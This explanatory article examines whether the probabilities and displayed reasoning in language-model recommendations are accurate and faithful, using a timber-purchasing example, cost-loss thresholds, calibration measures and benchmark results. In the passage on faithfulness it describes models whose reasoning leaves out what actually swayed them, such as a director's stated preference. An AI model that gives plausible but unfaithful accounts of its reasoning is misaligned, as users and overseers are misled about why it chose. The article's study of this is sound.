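# Probabilities and displayed reasoning in AI recommendations: do they help, and are they faithful?

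## What comes with an AI recommendation, and what would make it trustworthy?

An AI recommendation is advice from an artificial intelligence system to choose one option in a decision that a person or organisation makes. For example, a purchasing manager or a patient weighing two treatments might ask for one. Today the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its output can also include an estimate of how likely the advice is to be right, and step-by-step reasoning. Whether these additions are good reasons to believe the advice depends on how the model produced them and what the reader does with them.

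Take a furniture maker that needs timber by 1 March and must choose between suppliers A and B. Its purchasing manager asks a language model, which could answer in any of these ways:

- "Choose supplier B."
- "Choose supplier B. I am 80% confident."
- "Choose supplier B. I am 80% confident. B costs 4% more, but it delivered 11 of its last 12 orders on time, against 7 of 12 for A, and a late delivery would stop your production line."

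With the bare version, the manager can rely only on her general opinion of the model. The percentage lets her weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would do, and perhaps decide to call both suppliers first. The reasons give her delivery records she can look up and a judgment she can dispute (perhaps a stopped production line costs less than the model assumed). But she can't see from her screen where the 80% came from, or whether the delivery records influenced the choice of B.

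### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of them, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

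P(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × p(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Because of the random draw, the model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. The model also takes its own earlier output as input at every step, so what it has already written can influence what it writes next.

A chain of thought uses that second property. It is text that a model writes before its answer and can use in producing that answer. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), a plain-language account from a Canadian AI institute, gives the example of counting pamphlets packed in boxes of several sizes. The model writes out the arithmetic before the total, so the last step starts from subtotals already in the text.

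Early language models did this mainly when a user asked for it, but reasoning models do it routinely. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, explains that a model that answers at once has no room for scratch work or for changing its approach partway. With "thinking" switched on, the same model can restate the question, try an approach, check an intermediate result and abandon a path that fails. The hidden reasoning can be much longer than the visible answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and in its sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning.

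By late 2026, the difference between the two kinds of model is often a setting. ChatGPT users can choose how much GPT-6 thinks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Developers cannot turn off thinking on several of Anthropic's newest models, but those models may still skip it for simple requests. So two recommendations can look alike on screen even if the model wrote pages of reasoning before one and none before the other.

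### Where a probability comes from, and what it is about

The manager's "80%" is a stated probability, which is a number or a phrase such as "very likely" in the model's output. Research papers often call it verbalized confidence. The model writes it token by token, like the rest of its output. Training may have taught the model to write suitable numbers in suitable places, but nothing in the way it generates text requires the number to come from a calculation about suppliers.

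The model also computes a different number, the token probability, which the user normally does not see. When it is about to name a supplier, it might give the token "B" a probability of 0.93 and "A" a probability of 0.06. These probabilities measure how strongly the model favours a piece of text, which is not quite the same as how strongly it favours a recommendation. "Choose B" and "Go with the second supplier" give the same advice, so the probability of that advice is spread over both wordings and many others. A chain of thought adds a further difficulty. If the reasoning ends with "so B is the better choice", the next mention of "B" may have a probability close to 1 simply because the text has already chosen B. Any uncertainty was earlier in the reasoning, at points where sampling a different token would have led towards A.

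Asking the model the same question repeatedly can reveal that earlier uncertainty. If 14 of 20 runs recommend B, the sample agreement is 70%. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it takes 20 runs instead of one and gives only a rough estimate. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so a second batch could easily produce 12 or 16 votes for B. The result also depends on how randomly the software draws tokens. Software that always picked the most probable token would give much the same answer every time, even if another token were almost as probable. Users cannot always adjust this randomness. *Thinking Mode*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's guide to its reasoning feature, states that the usual settings for randomness have no effect in that mode. High agreement also doesn't show that a recommendation is correct,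 because a model with a firm but false belief about supplier A will give the same answer in all 20 runs.

One recommendation can therefore carry an 80%, a 93% and a 70% at the same time, without any error in arithmetic.

It can also be unclear what the number refers to. "I am 80% confident" may mean that B is probably the better choice, or that B will probably deliver by 1 March. Suppose that B has a 60% chance of delivering on time, A has a 45% chance, and they are otherwise alike. A model could then assign a 95% probability to B being the better choice and a 40% probability to B delivering late. A manager who read "95% confident" as a delivery forecast would wrongly conclude that she needed no reserve stock.

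The forecast can be checked on 1 March, but the claim that B was the better choice is harder to check because it depends partly on what A would have done with the order, which nobody will observe. Researchers often avoid this problem by testing models on exam questions with an answer key, which real decisions seldom have. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisers, points out that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer. In those cases, an "80% chance of being right" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies what counts as right.

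Token probability and sample agreement are easy to misread as the chance of an outcome, but both describe the model's tendency to give an answer. If 14 runs out of 20 name B, that does not mean B has a 70% chance of delivering on time. To get a delivery forecast from repeated runs, one could ask each run for the probability of delivery by 1 March and average these stated probabilities.

### What the reader sees of the reasoning

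Displayed reasoning, the reasoning a user sees, can be the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, or an explanation written after the model has settled on its answer. Of these, only the chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model writes it first. A summary at best gives the main points of the chain of thought. An explanation written afterwards may still describe the choice correctly.

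The layout of a reply alone does not show which of these the reader has. If a model without a hidden chain of thought writes its reasons before its recommendation, the reasons are a chain of thought. If it writes "Choose B" and then the reasons, they are an explanation after the fact. A reasoning model, however, may have already reached a decision in its hidden text, even if the visible reply gives the reasons first. The sample response in Anthropic's guide, which finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, is an example. The summarised thinking works through the divisions and arrives at 21. The reply then introduces the Euclidean algorithm and starts the divisions again. The second account matches the first in this case, but a reader who had only the reply could not know that.

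Most large developers do not share the full chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a company post of November 2026, users normally see the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools such as web search, but not the chain of thought itself. The company's guide for developers describes the same arrangement for its programming interface (API), which other firms use to build products on its models, except that the API provides the summary only if the developer asks for it.

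Anthropic's interface returns either a summary or an empty field. The empty field is the default on its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and no setting returns the raw text. On several of these models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the reply itself may be refused. Google offers optional "thought summaries" for the Gemini models and also withholds the full thoughts. Of the four, only DeepSeek has an interface that returns the chain of thought itself, in a separate field next to the answer. OpenAI does make the raw chain of thought available for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks providers to return the raw text with the reply unless the request excludes it.

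All of this describes what developers receive. A bank or hospital that builds an advice tool on one of these interfaces decides what to show users, and the AI companies' own chat apps may differ from their interfaces in some details.

When Anthropic provides a summary of a model's reasoning, a different model writes it, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas. Even so, the summary may misrepresent the chain of thought, or the chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Summaries can also include details of doubtful use. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model has to name the capital of France. The summary includes a plan to add "just a hint of that charm", but the reply is one plain sentence stating that the capital is Paris.

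### Plausible and faithful

A convincing explanation may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation. The standard terms for this difference come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing systems that predates reasoning models. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a separate program that learns from human-written examples to explain a model's decisions will tend to produce plausible text, but the text is not guaranteed to be faithful.

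Suppose the furniture maker's question had mentioned in passing that the managing director likes supplier B, and that this remark tipped the model towards B. The sentence about delivery records would then be plausible and unfaithful, even with every figure in it correct. Had the model answered "B, because your director prefers it", the explanation would have been faithful and the manager would have known to discount the advice. So a faithful explanation need not be a good argument. Part of its use is that it exposes bad ones. (How often models leave such influences out of their reasoning is a matter for experiment, and Amii's account reports that the omissions are common enough to make the chain of thought an unreliable record.)

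Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would act on it with legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation can persuade people whether or not the model is correct.

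So nobody can establish that an explanation is faithful by reading it and finding it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Good results among users do not establish faithfulness either, which they illustrate with a thought experiment. A system highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered most to the model's decision, but it actually picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust decisions that come with highlighted commas, and they make better choices as a result, even though the highlights misrepresent the model's reasoning every time.

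Evidence about faithfulness comes from intervention, which means changing something and observing whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. If an explanation names certain parts of the input as decisive, removing them should change the decision, and removing the rest should not. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse the assumptions behind these tests, such as the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses their definitions and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. It cites a 2018 finding that some methods give the same explanations even after someone randomly scrambles the model's internal parameters, so those explanations cannot be describing the model.

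There is reason to expect a chain of thought to be faithful, because the answer comes after it and can draw on it, which isn't true of an explanation from a separate program. Its faithfulness still needs to be tested. Researchers once considered attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of the input, self-explanatory for similar reasons, and later work cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that any claim of built-in transparency is unproven until someone verifies it. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. The practical question is how faithful an explanation is, on which tasks and for which inputs.

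The same distinction applies to a probability. A model might write "80%" after every recommendation and happen to be right four times in five. The figure would be accurate over the long run but wouldn't reflect the model's uncertainty in the case at hand. Another model might be almost certain of a false claim and write "99%", which would report its confidence faithfully but be useless to the reader.

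### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in terms of a "contract", a specific thing the system should do, such as picking the supplier more likely to deliver. A person trusts the system to fulfill the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts being vulnerable to its actions, so trust in this sense requires that she perceive some risk.

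The paper calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, suppose somebody secretly replaced the manager's model with a worse one that wrote equally fluent replies. Her trust was warranted if it would fall after the replacement; otherwise it rested on something else, perhaps the fluency. Trust can also be at the right level by luck, as when a manager trusts a model because she likes the company's logo and the model happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust therefore need not be warranted. Stated probabilities and displayed reasoning could help by showing the reader how trustworthy the model is, but only if they change when the model gets worse.

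Reliance is what the person does: whether she acts on the advice. It can part company with trust, since people may accept advice from a system about which they have reservations, as earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* found. Experiments on decisions mostly measure reliance, because they can observe it. In a common design a participant answers alone, sees the AI's recommendation and then gives a final answer. With two options, four of the possible outcomes show whether the participant relied on the right party:

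| Person's first answer | AI's recommendation | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance on oneself |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Two ratios measure this. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her own answer, out of those where she was initially right and the AI was wrong. If the manager switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps her answer in 4 of 10 of the second, she scores 75% and 40%. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% and 0%. A single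 figure for how often people follow the advice would not separate the two kinds of case, so *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, analyses trials with correct and incorrect advice separately.

Researchers have not settled on one scheme for classifying reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares the main ones and includes the case in which the person and the AI both start out wrong but the final answer is right. This is appropriate reliance under one scheme and "beneficial under-reliance" under another. A deeper problem is that all such labels depend on the outcome. A manager who follows advice with a true 80% chance of being right has acted sensibly, but one time in five her decision will still appear in the table as following a wrong recommendation. The measure is therefore more informative about a long run of decisions than about any one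 of them.

There are four things to test about the "80%" and the sentence about delivery records. The first is whether the probability is accurate, meaning that claims given 80% come true about 80% of the time. The second is whether the probability is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's own uncertainty about this order. The third is whether the reasoning describes what actually led the model to recommend B. The fourth is whether the manager chooses better with these additions than with the bare recommendation, or merely follows it more often.

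## What can a decision-maker do with a probability?

A probability lets a decision-maker compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it might prevent. Suppose the furniture maker has ordered its timber from supplier B. If the timber comes late, the production line stops and the firm loses $100,000. The manager can buy reserve stock for $20,000 to keep the line running, but she has to decide before she knows whether B will deliver on time.

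### When to act

Meteorologists have studied this choice since the early twentieth century as the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, an introduction from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, writes C for the cost of the precaution and L for the loss if the event occurs without it. For the manager, C is 20 and L is 100:

| | Timber late | Timber on time |
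|---|---|---|
| Buys reserve stock | 20 | 20 |
| Does not buy | 100 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the timber comes late. Buying costs C whatever happens. Not buying costs L with probability p, which averages p × L over many such orders. Buying is therefore cheaper when

C < p × L, or p > C/L.

The manager's threshold for buying reserves is a 20/100, or 20%, chance of late delivery. At 10%, going without reserves costs 10 on average, so she should take the risk. At 30%, it costs 30 on average, so she should buy them. If the model's "80% confident" means an 80% chance that B delivers on time, the chance of lateness is exactly 20% and the two options cost the same on average.

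A precaution that only partly works has a higher threshold. If a late delivery still cost 40 even with the reserve stock, the stock would prevent a loss of 60 rather than 100, and the threshold would rise to 20/60, or 33%.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states an equivalent rule for medicine. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. In the manager's case, B is 80, because she avoids a loss of 100 but pays 20, and H is 20. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 4), which is 20% again.

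Often a decision-maker can also find out more before acting. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two probability thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between. Suppose the manager could pay 2 to send someone to B's yard, who would learn for certain whether the timber will be ready. She would then buy reserves only when she needed them, spending an average of 2 + 20p in total. That is cheaper than doing nothing if p is above 2.5%, and cheaper than buying reserves straight away if p is below 90%, so she should inspect first when p is between those values. A less reliable inspection would narrow this range.

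### Why the same probability can justify different actions

Suppose B also supplies a boatbuilder, who can buy reserve stock for the same 20 but would lose 400 from a late delivery. His threshold is 5%. If the model's probability of a late delivery is 10%, he should buy reserve stock and the furniture maker should not, even though they agree on every fact about B.

Thresholds in real decisions vary in the same way. Richardson collects estimates of C/L of about 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A bare recommendation has to assume one threshold for everybody. In Richardson's data on rain forecasts five days ahead, a yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have brought. Users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from it. Probabilities helped a much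 wider range of users, since each could apply a suitable threshold. (They came from a whole set of forecasts rather than one, so some of the improvement may be due to the additional information.)

The stakes need not be financial. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease:

threshold = weight × harm of treatment / (share of harm that treatment prevents × harm of the disease)

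Suppose a treatment seriously harms 2% of patients, the untreated disease seriously harms 25%, and treatment prevents 80% of the disease's harm. A patient who minds both harms equally should accept treatment if the probability of disease is above 0.02/(0.8 × 0.25), or 10%. For a patient who minds the treatment's harms twice as much as the disease's, the threshold is 20%. If each has a 15% chance of having the disease, the first should accept treatment and the second should decline it.

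### What a wrong number costs

Suppose the model states a 10% chance of lateness for a kind of order that actually comes late 30% of the time. The manager buys no reserves and expects to lose an average of 10 per order. She actually loses an average of 30, more than the 20 the stock would have cost. The boatbuilder, whose threshold is 5%, would buy at either probability, so the error doesn't affect his decision. An error changes a person's decision only when the stated probability and the true one fall on opposite sides of that person's threshold.

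The manager chose the more expensive option, and her budget was wrong. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard, decision calibration, that rules out both problems. For any rule that turns predictions into actions, we can calculate the average loss it should produce if the predictions are correct. The predictions are decision-calibrated if this figure matches the actual average loss for every decision-maker in a specified group. Someone in that group can then act as if the predictions were true and do at least as well as she would with another member's rule. She also knows in advance what her average loss will be.

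Zhao and colleagues tested this on images of skin lesions. Their model gave probabilities for seven conditions, and an imaginary hospital used them to decide whether to treat. The hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the probabilities implied. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities, the predicted and true losses almost matched. In a broader test with 500 randomly generated sets of stakes, the adjustment made losses more predictable but reduced them only slightly.

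With enough past cases, a user can make a simpler correction herself. If orders given a 10% chance of lateness consistently arrive late 30% of the time, she can read "10%" as 30%.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers call stated probabilities calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Only a collection of answers can be calibrated or miscalibrated, not a single answer.

Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The measure depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them would not change it.

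Forecasts can clearly distinguish wetter occasions from drier ones and still give high probabilities that are much too high, as happened with 85 rain forecasts reported in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). When forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When they put it at 80% or more, it rained only 50% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such mismatches in one number. The analyst groups answers with similar stated probabilities into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

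ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average stated probability|

If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. Ten answers are weak evidence, though, because a perfectly calibrated source would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

Binning can also hide calibration errors. Suppose that half the answers in a bin have a stated probability of 82% and are all right, while the other half have a stated probability of 98% and are right 80% of the time. The average stated probability and the share of right answers are both 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the less confident answers are right more often.

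ECE usually covers only the probability of the model's top answer. Zhao and colleagues show that this kind of calibration is enough to choose between giving that answer and saying "I don't know", but is enough for few other decisions. For example, a skin classifier might output "harmless mole, 70%" and be right 70% of the time. The decision to treat depends on how much of the other 30% is melanoma, and the classifier's probability for melanoma could still be badly wrong.

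Calibrating the full set of probabilities would solve this, but the data needed to verify it can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues need less data because they require calibration only for people who choose among a limited number of actions. According to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024), this standard is still computationally inefficient, even with only two actions.

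### The Brier score

Brier's 1950 paper also introduced the most common measure that reflects both calibration and discrimination. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his original scores are twice as large.)

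Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance that each of ten timber orders will arrive on time, and seven do. Each on-time order scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each late one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score is the average, (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25.

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, splits the score into three parts. If the analyst groups predictions that have the same stated probability,

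Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

- **Miscalibration** is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group. There is one group here, so it is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Murphy's own word for it is "reliability", although a smaller value is better.
- **Resolution** is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. With only one group, it is 0.
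- **Base uncertainty** depends only on the events. If a share b of them happen, it is b × (1 − b), in this case 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

So 0.25 = 0.04 − 0 + 0.21. The table compares these predictions with two other sets for the same ten orders. The last column shows the manager's average cost per order if she buys reserves whenever the stated chance of lateness exceeds 20%.

| Stated chance of on-time delivery | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score | Expense |
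|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 30 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 20 |
| 100% for five (all on time), 40% for five (two on time) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 10 |

The constant 70% is perfectly calibrated. It saves the manager 10 per order compared with the constant 90% because she buys reserves, but she has to buy them for every order. The predictions in the last row are no better calibrated, but they halve her costs again because she can use them to tell which orders need reserves.

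Anyone who knows an event's overall frequency can be calibrated by always giving that frequency as the forecast. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the aim of forecasting as making predictions as concentrated as possible while keeping them calibrated.

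Miscalibration is also easier to repair than poor resolution. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can fix miscalibration, but relabelling the numbers cannot add resolution. However, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that splitting the score on a sample of past forecasts overestimates what recalibration could achieve.

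A good overall score doesn't guarantee that the predictions suit a particular user. The Brier score can be rescaled so that 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect. Richardson shows that this rescaled score equals the average value of the forecasts to users whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the score was only 0.06, yet users with the most favourable thresholds got about 60% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have given them.

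### Why some scores reward honesty

Brier was worried about forecasters who "play the system" by reporting whatever would score best rather than what they believed. His score gives them no reason to. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. Her expected score is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

She cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. This scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that honest reporting is the unique best strategy.

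Some reasonable-looking scores do not give forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Accuracy, which counts only whether the most probable answer was right, does not penalize honesty, but it gives 51% and 99% the same credit. A forecaster can also bring expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero without distinguishing between cases, by reporting the base rate every time.

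Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It punishes false certainty far more severely. If an event given 99% fails to happen, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9, whereas the Brier penalty barely moves from 0.98 to nearly 1. That difference matters to people with very low thresholds, for whom a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk may call for different actions. (Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) most recent work treats lower as better, so readers should check which convention a paper uses.)

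### Where the rule stops working

The threshold C/L gives the lowest average expense over many decisions, but some decisions are made only once. If one stopped production line would bankrupt a firm, it cannot rely on later savings to make up for the loss. Richardson allows for this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the decision-maker. A risk-averse manager would then buy reserves at a probability below 20%.

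Even good calibration guarantees little about a single case. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee holds for a hospital treating many patients, not for each patient. Probabilities can also be calibrated overall but wrong for a subgroup, such as timber orders in winter, if opposite errors in other cases offset the subgroup's errors.

The event also needs a clear definition. "Late" could mean one missing plank on 1 March or no timber until April. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a more serious confusion in medicine. When doctors treat a patient to prevent a second blood clot, that clot is both the "disease" and the outcome they want to avoid. The relevant probability is then the chance of a second clot, and the threshold for treating is the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. With the earlier figures of 2% and 80%, that threshold is 2.5% instead of 10%. A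 doctor who compared an 8% risk of a second clot with the 10% threshold would wrongly withhold treatment. Sometimes nobody can check the probability because nobody learns the outcome, for example when a hospital loses touch with its patients.

The probability that a recommendation is right depends on what "right" means. Suppose the chance of late delivery is 30% and the model recommends buying reserve stock. If "right" means that the manager turns out to need the stock, the advice has a 30% chance of being right. If it means that buying has the lowest expected cost, the advice is certainly right, given her costs. And if the owner would accept a higher average cost to avoid tying up money in timber, whether the advice is right depends on that preference, which can't be determined from delivery records. The manager would do better to ask for the probability of late delivery and apply her own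 costs to it.

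## How accurate are the probabilities language models state?

The manager can usefully compare a model's probability with her 20% threshold only if the probability is roughly accurate. In most tests, models' stated probabilities are too high, sometimes by more than 40 percentage points, but the size of the error depends heavily on the questions.

In an early study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a language model to state how sure it was. Later studies simply asked models for probabilities, and Cacioli (2026) summarises two of the main results in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback could state probabilities that were better calibrated than their token probabilities, although the stated probabilities were still too high when the request was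 plain. Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of asking and found that the models remained miscalibrated. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor token probabilities to training on human feedback, whose rewards are not proper scoring rules and so do not favour honest probabilities.

### Frontier models

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, almost always states a confidence near 100%. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, it gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, which implies about two errors, but 21 of the answers were wrong. In a version of the test that buried the evidence, the model gave 118 answers with a confidence of 90% or more, and 81.4% were right. It gave only five answers a lower confidence, and four of those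 were wrong. Lower confidence was therefore a useful warning, but it flagged only four of the model's 26 errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied its stated confidence more.

Errors are larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert-level questions that reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Some of its questions or official answers were themselves faulty. *HLE-Verified* (2026) gives results before and after corrections:

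| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 points | 38.8% | 46 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 points | 43.3% | 36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 points | 46.8% | 32 points |

A wrong answer key makes a correct and confident answer look like overconfidence. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points. So part of the overconfidence in the original results came from the exam, but most of it remained after the corrections. (The benchmark has its own formula for calibration error, so these figures may not be comparable with the ones below.)

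The same generation of models was better calibrated on proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models differed more at the highest confidence level, which matters to anyone who acts only on very confident answers. There, the gap between confidence and accuracy was under 1 percentage point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude and 12 for Gemini.

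*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, where lower is better and a model that always answers "50%" gets 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 at its standard setting scored 0.117. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Pro, scored 0.367, so its users would have been better off ignoring its confidence. It also did worse than Google's older 2.5 models. Within each generation the larger model scored better, so size is a better guide to a model's score than release date.

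The same benchmark includes questions classed as unknowable, and on these the strong models were underconfident instead. They stated 25%, the benchmark's value for "I don't know", even though their guesses were right far more than 25% of the time.

None of these four studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Small open models

Results for small models that anyone can download are considerably worse. They are weak evidence about the most capable models, but they matter to a firm that runs a small model on its own computers.

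Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence in wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as in right ones. Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, averaged 0.34 on mathematics benchmarks and 0.47 on general ones.

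Cacioli found a more extreme result with Gemma 3 4B, a still smaller model. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2% right. Its confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.554 (chance is 0.5).

### Does reasoning first improve the number?

A model that checks its work before answering has more to base an estimate on. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that this helps. They compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The main results list identical figures for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which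 looks like a copying error. Leaving out both still gives 21 of 24.)

Greater accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen and its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-Instruct, both answered about 72% of the trivia questions correctly, but R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042 and Qwen2.5-Instruct had one of 0.129. Qwen2.5-Instruct stated a confidence of either 85% or 95% for more than 80% of its answers.

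Yoon and colleagues then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and had the model state its confidence again from the edited text. When they cut the passages where it explored alternatives or backtracked, the ECE on trivia rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Cutting the passage about its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063. Considering other answers seems to help calibration more than reflecting on how sure to be.

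Mei and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five datasets and found that stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers. They also varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose much more.

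They also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Because all of these answers were wrong, the calibration error is just the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so the extra reasoning made the models state higher confidence in their wrong answers.

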